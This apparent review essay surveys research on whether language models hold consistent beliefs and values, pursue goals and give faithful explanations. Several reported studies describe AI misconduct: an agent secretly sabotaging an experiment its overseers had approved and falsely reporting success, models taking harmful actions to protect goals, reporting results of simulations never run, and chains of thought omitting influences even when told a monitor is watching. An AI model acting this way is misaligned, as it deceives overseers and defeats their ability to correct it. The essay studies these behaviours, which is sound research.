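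This is good evidence that strong models give consistent answers, but much weaker evidence that they have beliefs in any richer sense, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. A hospital's risk formula with a set of cut-offs would pass the kidney test perfectly. An interpretationist can reply that no kidney formula could also play Werewolf, and breadth does make it more useful to attribute beliefs to a system. But all three domains involved a single decision about a yes-or-no question, which is a small part of what AI agents do. The experiment also assumes that a model has one belief about each case, whereas the study's separate branching experiment found that beliefs shift with the reasoning a model happens to write.

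### Do the probabilities add up?

Stricter tests look for contradictions. Suppose one of two teams must win a match, and a model gives one team a 60% chance and the other 50%. It might then be willing to pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if the first team wins, and 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if the second wins. If it buys both, it spends £1.10 and gets back £1 whoever wins. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. One exists whenever someone's probabilities break the basic rules of probability.

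Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books (sets of bets that guarantee a loss) in three models' forecasts of real events. They checked whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes summed to 100%, whether a broad event was at least as likely as a narrower one it included, and whether two descriptions of the same event got the same probability. When they asked a model related questions in separate chats, it usually broke the rule being tested in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the questions in a single chat, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

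So the stronger models could apply the rules when they could see their earlier answers. Filbry and colleagues infer that answers in separate chats have no persistent, shared representation to draw on. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* provides similar evidence from a riddle game. The researchers told a model to choose a secret target and answer yes-or-no questions about it, but the target shifted from turn to turn. This was probably because the choice appeared nowhere in the text, so the model had nothing to stay consistent with.

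These violations conflict less with Smolin and Wilder's results than they seem to. A model that puts a patient's risk at 42% in one chat and 39% in another is inconsistent, and someone could in theory profit from the inconsistency. But a difference that small would rarely change which of two patients the model ranked as more likely to be ill.

Beliefs also have to change consistently when evidence arrives, following Bayes' theorem. Suppose a model assigns a 10% probability to a patient having a disease, which is odds of 1 to 9, and estimates that a certain test result is three times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it. After that result, it should put the odds at 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. An answer of 60% would contradict its earlier estimates, and an observer could tell this without knowing anything about the disease.

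According to Filbry and colleagues, *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of gap by comparing each model's updated beliefs about four hypotheses with what Bayes' rule gives from the model's own starting probabilities and its own estimates of how well the evidence fitted each hypothesis. Some ways of having a model take in evidence gave nearly Bayesian results, while with others the model seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better performance on the task than exact Bayesian calculation did.

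Chen and colleagues say this happens because the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong. In the example above, if the test result is ten times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it, the correct answer is about 53%. The model that jumped to 60% would be much closer than the one that followed its own stated probabilities and got 25%. A system can therefore become less accurate as it becomes more consistent, and forcing a model to follow its stated probabilities would sometimes make its decisions worse.

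Time to reason makes a big difference. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight classes of protein, and a model had to identify a sample's class by choosing among six experiments. The prompt contained all the probabilities it needed. Without reasoning, every model they tested ended up giving the true class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian program did. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the program.

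In a harder version, the calculation had no exact solution. Models recognised that they needed a simulation, but sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run. When Filbry and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, the model wrote and ran the simulation, and it too matched the ideal program. A hospital or laboratory worried about incoherent probabilities can therefore fix much of the problem by keeping related questions in one chat and giving the model tools.

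### Confidence that does not match action

Probabilities that are consistent with each other are of little use if the system doesn't act on them. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared the confidence of seven models released in 2024 and 2025 with their actions.

In the first experiment, the models estimated the chances of future events and then bet on them at market odds. If a model estimates that an event is 80% likely and the market price implies 60%, it should bet that the event will happen. No model bet in line with its own estimates more than 79% of the time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini bet against theirs more often than not. Most of the models bet sensibly on a fair coin when the market had mispriced it, so they could handle the task itself.

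A market price is also evidence, so a sensible bettor might revise an estimate after seeing one. But a bettor who moves part of the way from 80% towards 60% would still bet on the same side, just with a smaller stake.

In another experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool that the prompt described as reliable. They used it more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was usually only moderate, and for some combinations of model and confidence measure it was close to zero. When Pal and colleagues told the models that their answers were wrong, the models tended to defend confident answers more than doubtful ones, though far from consistently. A model's calibration, meaning how closely its stated confidence matched how often it was right, was a poor predictor of whether it acted on that confidence.

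One explanation is that Pal and colleagues were not measuring the beliefs behind the models' actions. They estimated confidence in several ways, including asking the model for it, inferring it from the probabilities of the model's next words, and checking how often repeated answers agreed. These three methods gave different results. Pal and colleagues find this explanation convincing but also think it plausible that a model has no fixed confidence to measure. Both explanations could be true. In the challenge experiment, asking the smaller models to end their answers with a percentage made their later behaviour noticeably more consistent, which suggests that a belief can become more stable once the model has written it down.

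Differences in method may also account for much of the contrast with Smolin and Wilder, who asked models to reason before each answer, pooled many answers about each case and included newer models. Other recent results are mixed. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models chose experiments that agreed well with their stated beliefs, although they overreacted to new data. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes models whose stated confidence was informative but which kept answering even when they could decline and a wrong answer carried a heavy penalty. For now, someone who wants an agent to stop and ask when it is unsure should test for that behavior rather than infer it from good calibration.

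### Fitting values to choices

Smolin and Wilder told the models how bad each mistake would be, so they were studying beliefs, and their results don't show what a model prefers when nobody tells it what to value. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure those preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then made 23 models choose between pairs of these outcomes, showing each pair in both orders.

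Mazeika and colleagues looked for a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that higher numbers go with preferred outcomes. Since models don't always answer the same way, they gave each outcome an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is then:

Pr(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

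Here Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If *x*'s average utility is one unit higher than *y*'s and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. These models also rarely made circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, under 1% of sampled triples were circular, compared with about 25% for random choices. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense".

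A fitted utility function alone doesn't support that conclusion. Imagine a program that always picks whichever description comes first in the alphabet. It would never choose in a circle, picking A over B, B over C, and C over A, and a utility function would predict its choices perfectly, even between new pairs. The same is true of any complete ranking without circles, because one can number the items from the bottom up. But the program doesn't value anything the descriptions are about, and rewording "a pet parrot" as "one pet parrot" could change its ranking.

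Mazeika and colleagues did more than fit utilities to a model's choices. They also checked whether the utility a model gave to a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, matched the average utility of its possible results. The match was closer in more capable models, and the alphabetical program would fail this test. They also asked open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, so the fitted values are connected to freer choices but don't account for almost 40% of them.

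Mazeika and colleagues' best-known result is harder to interpret. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers note that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly, and they think the fitted numbers reveal hidden values. But on an interpretationist view, the denial also counts as behaviour. If the fitted numbers predict forced choices but not what the model says or does elsewhere, they describe its preferences poorly.

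### Making one option better

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models' preferences stay consistent when details of the options change. Suppose a model would rather see an endangered frog recover than receive a free holiday. If the frog's recovery becomes more secure and nothing else changes, the model should still choose the frog. If it switches to the holiday, it has contradicted itself, unless it thinks the more secure recovery is worse.

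Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' collection and used a language model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They kept the 100 seven-step ladders that passed their checks. Models then chose between each step and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed on a given ladder and statement if it never chose a step less often than the step before it.

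Across 16 model versions, the average pass rate was 59.5%. It ranged from 10.1% for a model with no training beyond text prediction to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. The models understood the ladders. When they compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Their preferences became inconsistent only when they had to weigh the steps against something else.

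The pass mark is strict, because a model fails if it chooses the ladder ten times out of 20 at one step and nine times at the next. But a model that doesn't respond to the improvements at all will pass. If it always takes the holiday, however well the frog is doing, its rate never falls. Opus 4.6's choices changed notably little from step to step, so part of its high score may come from not responding to the improvements.

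Mazeika and colleagues had found that coherence grows with scale. Ajayi and colleagues did not find this within the GPT-5.4 family, where the mid-sized model did best and reasoning helped all three:

| Model | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning doesn't always help, however. It lowered the pass rate of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

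### Are beliefs more consistent than values?

Strong models look consistent in Smolin and Wilder's experiment and inconsistent in Ajayi and colleagues', but much of this contrast comes from how the researchers scored consistency. Smolin and Wilder gave models credit for getting the order of cases mostly right. Ajayi and colleagues also used a similarly lenient measure. They used each step's position on its ladder to predict held-out choices, and ranked them correctly 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the steps. Filbry and colleagues used a strict test of beliefs and found many contradictions. In both their beliefs and their preferences, models show a strong overall pattern with many small violations.

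There is probably a real difference as well. When a prompt gives a patient's age and blood pressure, those facts move separate answers about kidney disease towards the same figure. No such evidence settles how much religious freedom matters compared with a cleaner river. Ajayi and colleagues found a pattern that fits this. With reasoning on, the average pass rate was 89% for ladders about life and species, but 39% for personal freedom and 43% for religion. They suggest that models are less coherent where their training text contains genuine moral disagreement.

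In the biopsy example, the probability of cancer is a belief, and the harm of missing a cancer relative to that of a needless biopsy is a value. On the evidence so far, a hospital has more reason to expect a strong model to be consistent when it estimates the probability than when it chooses the value. It would be sensible to have doctors and patients decide the relative harm and to put that figure in the prompt, since the strongest models seem to apply such figures in much the same way however they are worded.

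## Do AI agents pursue the goals they are given?

A model can apply the figures in its prompt consistently and still pursue a goal poorly in a longer task, such as repairing a fault or booking a flight. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system uses its abilities to bring about a given outcome. It is hard to measure because results also depend on how capable the system is.

Suppose an agent has to book the cheapest flight and clicks on the first result. It will succeed on a website that sorts flights by price and fail on one that lists sponsored flights first, even though it ignores price on both. Failure doesn't show whether an agent was pursuing its goal either, since a beginner can lose at chess while trying to win.

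*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) attributes many failures on long tasks to chance. Software picks each of a model's steps by a random draw, and an unlucky draw can take the agent off the routes that lead to a solution. The further it drifts, the less likely it is to recover. The same model can therefore complete a task on one run and fail it on the next. If it fails every time, it probably lacks the ability.

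### Predicting behaviour from a goal

If an agent is pursuing a goal, someone who knows the goal should be able to predict its actions better than someone who doesn't. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea, which comes from Dennett, into a number. In its example, a mouse stands between two squares and can tell which one contains cheese, which was placed at random. An observer with no theory about the mouse would give each direction a 50% chance, while one who thinks it wants cheese would expect it to go toward the cheese more than half the time.

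How much more often depends on how competent the mouse is. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of competence, and for each level they assume the most random behaviour that would achieve it. For a single decision, this gives:

*P*(action) ∝ exp(*β* × *U*(action))

Here *U* is the expected value of the action's result and *β* is the level of competence. When *β* is 0, the mouse moves at random, and as *β* grows it chooses the better option more reliably. The researchers pick the *β* that best predicts what the mouse really does, and compare those predictions with random guesses among the *n* available options:

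goal-directedness = average of [ln *P*(action) − ln(1/*n*)]

Suppose getting the cheese is worth 1, missing it is worth −1, and the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting *β* is ln 2, which predicts exactly 80%. The score is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

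MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on simulated agents in a small grid with a cliff along one edge. Scores fell as the agents acted more randomly. They also fell when the researchers enlarged the target area, even though the agents still played perfectly, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming for it. The measure therefore partly addresses the problem in the flight example, where success was too easy to be much evidence of a goal.

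The measure handles failure less well. A mouse that wants cheese but has a blocked nose might go the right way only 60% of the time. It would then score 0.02, almost the same as a mouse with no interest in cheese, unless the researchers knew about the blocked nose and accounted for it.

The score also depends on which outcomes researchers think to measure. A mouse that always heads for the warmer end of the grid may look aimless if they record only whether it reaches the cheese. But any agent that always responds to a situation in the same way can count as perfectly directed at its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

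### Abilities that go unused

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) gave language models tasks with simulated wooden blocks. They also tested each ability that a task required on its own, to help distinguish models that couldn't do the task from models that weren't pursuing the goal.

| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities the researchers tested separately |
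|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Use the stated heights to divide the blocks into two towers, as equal as possible | Listing possible arrangements, working out their heights and picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Choose such an arrangement and build it, despite random errors and distracting text | The same three, plus building a requested arrangement |
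| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights at the start | All five |

Each measurement of a block had a random error, typically about 10% of its height. The prompt told the model this and explained that it could measure as often as it liked. From a model's errors when it only had to estimate heights, Everitt and colleagues simulated how tall its towers would be if it took the same care in the whole task. They then calculated:

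goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Suppose two randomly chosen blocks make a tower averaging 15 cm, and a model's measuring skills would let it average 16.8 cm. If its towers actually average 16.2 cm, its score is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1, because the formula compares its result with what its own skills allow.

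The eight models Everitt and colleagues tested in March and April 2025 are now old. They included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers also tried reasoning models, but these often invented the results of their own measurements, which made systematic testing difficult.

Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. They all took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it didn't, and it built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully.

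Long conversations were not the main reason the models fell short of their abilities. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

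The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on a separate test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait of a model, although every test involved blocks.

Low scores still have more than one possible explanation. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures each block only once could be pursuing that goal at the expense of the one in the prompt. A high score is also inconclusive, because a simple program that measures every block 50 times and stacks the two tallest would also score close to 1.

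### A map inside the model

Both of these measures are based only on the agent's behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also examines an agent's internal representations. In the study, GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small reasoning model from OpenAI, moved one square at a time towards a goal on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. Some grids were open and others were mazes.

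Arghal and colleagues let the agent see the whole grid at all times. They had hidden much of it in earlier trials, but the resulting failures did not show whether a model was pursuing the goal. In those trials, the agent ran into walls and returned to known dead ends. Even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, backtracked needlessly and moved towards known dead ends.

When the agent could see the grid, it made more mistakes as the grids became larger and more crowded. The researchers then mirrored the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, flipped them along the diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, although they should have made a large one if the agent merely had a habit of moving down and to the right.

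Next, Arghal and colleagues added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in 100% of runs. When they removed the door, the agent still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The agent could see that there was no door, so picking up the key was not a sensible precaution. In a third set of grids, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on matching grids with no key.

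Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with its instructions. So the agent was pursuing the assigned goal, but with a bias that nobody had asked for. An office agent might have a similar bias towards filling in every optional field on a form.

Much as in the Othello experiment, the researchers trained a separate small network, called a probe, to predict what was in each square of the grid from the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt. It was right about 70 to 75% of the time. The resulting map was blurry, with walls often missing and several squares marked as the goal, but the probe's best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average. After the model had reasoned about its move, the probe's accuracy fell to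 about 60%.

Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards. Before the model reasoned, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guesses. Random guessing is a weak baseline, since a path across an open grid often runs straight for several squares. The signals appear to contain a rough plan, but most of the detail concerns the next step.

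The maps offer a new way to interpret the agent's mistakes. If the agent turns left when the goal is on the right, it may have stopped pursuing the goal, or its map may show the goal in the wrong place. On average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. Some of these moves must match the map by coincidence, because on an open grid two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal. The share was 88.4% on grids with few walls and 37.4% in the mazes, where only one move is ever right.

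### What a decoded signal can show

A successful probe shows that the model's internal activity contains information about the grid, but not that the model uses this information to choose its moves. The prompt had also described the whole grid, so it is not very surprising that some trace of it remained. And a powerful enough probe might work out a route itself from the position of the goal. If that were happening, the largest probe should have consistently done best, but Arghal and colleagues tested probes of different sizes and found that it did not.

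Arghal and colleagues also made a preliminary test of whether the model uses the map. Like the Othello researchers, they altered the model's internal activity, replacing some of it with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Doing this in a single layer, at the positions the probes had read, had little effect. The agent's choices changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model processed the grid or just before it chose a move. Replacing all the activity where the model processes the grid is close to showing it a different grid, so this result doesn't show that the decoded map guides the agent.

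Even clear proof that an AI agent pursues the goal it is given would show only that it chooses actions to reach that goal, as a chess program does, and not that the goal is its own.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because behaviour is always consistent with more than one goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, or any cheese, or to stop being hungry, or to keep the cheese from another mouse. An AI agent that shortens a hospital's waiting list by booking operations could be trying to get patients treated or just to make the list shorter. The two goals produce the same behaviour until the agent finds out that it can delete names, which would shorten the list without treating anyone.

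Researchers can tell some of these goals apart by changing the situation. They could replace the cheese with bread, or give the hospital agent permission to delete records in a simulation. Each test leaves other possibilities open, but an observer rarely needs to rule them all out. The hospital needs to know whether its agent will delete patients' records, and it can test that without determining the agent's exact goal.

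Other agents make inference even harder. If a mouse moves away from the cheese while a rival is watching, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, an observer has to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system will reveal its goals, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that another program could not identify from a network's settings which task it had learned. This result is weak evidence against the kind of probe that Arghal and colleagues used, because both tasks were simple, sorting points into two groups, and the program used the networks' fixed settings instead of their activity during a task.

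Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures how well a particular model of goals fits a system, not a property of the system alone. An interpretationist, who already ties goals to successful prediction, can accept most of this. Rajcic and Søgaard are still open to using the measures as practical tools. They recommend watching agents in realistic simulations, which would be useful whatever a goal turns out to be.

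### When the situation changes

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that even an observer who knows an agent's exact goals may be unable to predict from its past behaviour what it will do in a new situation. This is because the agent's behaviour also depends on its beliefs about the world.

In their example, a medical AI always chooses the treatment it expects to help the most patients, and it has learned precisely how well each treatment works. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug that improves their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues describe two sets of beliefs the AI might have about how the disease works. Both fit everything anyone has observed, but they imply these recovery rates:

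| Treatment | Ordinary patients, under either set of beliefs | Patients on the second drug, under the first set | Patients on the second drug, under the second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The AI chooses B for ordinary patients whichever set of beliefs it has. For patients on the second drug, it will stick with B if it has the first set and switch to A if it has the second. Nobody can tell from its record which set it has, because no one has seen what happens to patients when a drug corrects a blood pressure problem they would otherwise have had.

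An AI's past behaviour is sometimes enough to rule out a bad choice in new circumstances. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when it is. The condition is easier to meet if the new circumstances were already common in the old setting, or if the AI has learned how its choices work in several different settings. But they also prove that no amount of past behaviour can rule out any decision when all we know is that something about the situation has changed.

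These results assume that the observer knows the AI's goal. Prediction is harder if the AI has learned to pursue something that only correlated with the intended goal in training, such as a good test result instead of good health. The observer can still make some predictions if they know the two are closely related. Without such knowledge, they cannot use the AI's past behaviour to rule out anything it might do.

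The proofs are about what behaviour alone can establish with certainty. A hospital often doesn't need certainty, and it can run a trial on patients who take the second drug. But it cannot safely treat a good record with one group of patients as proof of how the AI will act with a very different group.

### When the goal requires harm

An agent can also pursue its goal too hard. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) studied cases where a model must either do something harmful or give up its goal. It combined 14 goals with 18 harms and tested only Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open model.

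When the model had to choose with a single word, it was more likely to choose harm if the goal was important and more likely to refuse if the harm was severe. The importance of the goal and the severity of the harm, which the researchers had measured separately, accounted for more than half of the variation between cases.

They then put 94 of the conflicts into a simulated office mailbox. When the prompt gave the facts and stated that the harmful action was the only way to protect the goal, the model took that action in 45.3% of runs. When the model had the facts but had to work out what would protect the goal, the rate fell to 25.4%. When it also had to find the facts by searching the mailbox, the rate was 2.8%.

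The last figure looks reassuring, but in 84% of those runs the model neither took the harmful action nor refused it. Jaipersaud and Creager therefore split the rate of harm into two parts:

rate of harm = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

Because only 16% of runs reached a decision, a 2.8% rate of harm means that about one decision in six was harmful. A more capable model might reach a decision far more often, and we can't predict from the 2.8% how it would then choose. Low rates of harm in such tests can result from a lack of ability as easily as from good conduct.

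Newer models sometimes work against the goal they were assigned. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed agents in a fictional AI company that had overruled their objections to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. In one run it replaced a crucial file with zeros and reported that everything had gone well. Many of the 11 other models interfered openly, but only Kimi K2.6 did so secretly, in one of 20 runs.

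Lynch and colleagues caution that they searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. Their results therefore can't show how often this would happen in a real company, but they do show why it is risky to assume that an agent failed because it was incompetent. Someone who saw only that the experiment had produced no effect could have thought the agent had made an ordinary mistake, when it had worked out how to stop the experiment and had the skill to do so.

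## Are the reasons an AI system gives the reasons it acted on?

An AI agent's report of what it did can be false. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, secretly stopped an experiment and reported that everything had gone well. An agent's explanation of why it did something is harder to check. If an accountant says she refused to sign a company's accounts because a figure was wrong, she may be right about the figure, but her explanation may still be false if she dislikes the client and would have refused anyway.

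Acting for a purpose seems to require that the reason makes a difference to the action. An explanation is faithful if it matches the reasoning that actually produced the answer, a standard definition that Zaman and Srivastava (2025) adopt in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* A faithful explanation can describe bad reasoning, as when a doctor admits that she skipped a scan because she wanted to go home.

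### Slipping in a hint

Nobody can simply look up a model's true reasoning and compare it with the explanation. The usual test therefore plants a cause and checks whether the explanation mentions it:

1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question. Suppose it answers C.
2. They ask again and add a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A."
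3. If the model doesn't switch to A, they discard the case. If it does, the hint probably caused the switch, although models sometimes change their answers by chance.
4. They check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

The score is the share of switched answers whose explanations mention the hint. If hints change 40 answers and 10 of the 40 explanations mention the hint, the score is 25%.

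According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They arranged example answers in a pattern that hinted at a particular answer, or attributed an answer to an authority. These cues changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them.

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran the test on reasoning models in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so a long explanation is not evidence of a faithful one. When training rewarded the models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

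Young ran the same six types of hint on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1. Scores ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's training method predicted its score better than its size did. Small differences between models mean little, because three methods of judging the same explanations gave overall scores up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

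The chain of thought also reveals more than the answer a user reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had influenced. In 55.4% of cases, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint but the answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did. A user who read only the answers would have learned about the hint in roughly a third of cases. For many of the newest models, outsiders can see only a summary of the chain of thought, as *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* points out, so outside researchers have to judge the summary.

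### Clues in the mailbox

A professor's opinion in an exam question is an artificial case. AI agents get much of their information from emails, files and search results. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source matters. In one of their scenarios, a county board is about to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model has a clue to the user's politics. The clue is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as Slack messages, from which the model has to infer them. It comes either in the user's message or through a tool.

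Gema and colleagues then checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those views. This is stricter than asking whether it mentioned them. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the clue came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the user's views. The measure that matters most to someone supervising an agent is:

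unrecorded tailoring = share of answers that follow the user's views × share of those answers with no recorded decision to do so

If half the answers follow the user's views and the chain of thought doesn't show this influence in 40% of those, then the influence is missing from the chain of thought in 20% of all answers. Moving the clue from the message to a tool raised this figure by 3 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. Telling the models that a monitor would review their reasoning did not reliably eliminate these omissions.

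Some of these answers may have matched the user's views by chance, since each issue had only two sides. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out cases where the model took a firm position without any clue, but a model that hedges once can take a side the next time, even without a clue.

They also asked a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to spot tailored answers. Given one tailored and one untailored case, it would rate the tailored one higher a little over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting it read the chain of thought as well as the answer improved this by at most two percentage points, and made no detectable difference when the clue came from a tool.

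### Leaving something out

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A doctor might explain a prescription by describing the patient's symptoms without mentioning that a colleague had recommended the drug. The recommendation made her think of the drug, but the symptoms may still have persuaded her to prescribe it.

In Zaman and Srivastava's study of three small models, at least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful by the hint test. When the researchers replaced each failed explanation with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one. So at least some of the "unfaithful" text had contributed to the answers.

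The researchers also asked for many explanations of the same answer, reasoning that if explanations omitted the hint only because they were incomplete, some would include it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts in close to 90% of cases. But a user normally reads only one explanation, and a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each would be enough to produce about that result (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89%). When the hint was hidden in the question's formatting, extra attempts hardly helped.

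Their stronger argument is that a hint can act through the written reasoning without appearing in it. In *Thought Branches* (2025), researchers took reasoning that a hint had influenced but that didn't mention the hint, and added it one sentence at a time after the same question with no hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they added more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual. The word "Wait", which often marks a point where a model reconsiders, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. An interviewer who likes a candidate from the start may do something similar by asking easier questions and then citing the good answers. Her notes give real reasons for the job offer but leave out why the answers were so good.

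### Does the written reasoning matter?

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its later answers. They asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason about each case, such as how likely a player was to be the werewolf, without asking for a number. They collected five separate pieces of reasoning per case, then had the model continue each one five times, requiring a probability each time. With 30 cases, this produced 750 answers per model in each domain.

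If the reasoning were just decoration, answers that shared it would differ from one another as much as answers that didn't. In fact they clustered. Smolin and Wilder measured the clustering like this:

share explained = variance between pieces of reasoning / (variance between pieces + variance within them)

Suppose the average answer varies between pieces of reasoning with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and answers that follow the same piece also have a standard deviation of 6. The reasoning then explains 36/(36 + 36), or half, of the variance in answers. The measured shares were also typically around one half. Since the model and the case were the same in every branch, the shared text must have caused answers that followed the same reasoning to cluster.

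The experiment can't show which part of the text did so. If the reasoning ended by calling a player "almost certainly the werewolf", later answers could repeat that verdict without using any of the arguments for it.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded its confidence. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary, and the model nearly always kept the same answer after that. Gemma 4 26B often reached this point after 13 to 23% of its reasoning, while GPT-OSS-20B took 43 to 68%. Before the boundary, models sometimes settled on one answer and then switched to another, which is evidence of real revision.

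Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers at random in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to hard mathematics problems and counted how often the final answer survived:

| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% of answers unchanged | 95% unchanged |
| 50% | 27% unchanged | 72% unchanged |

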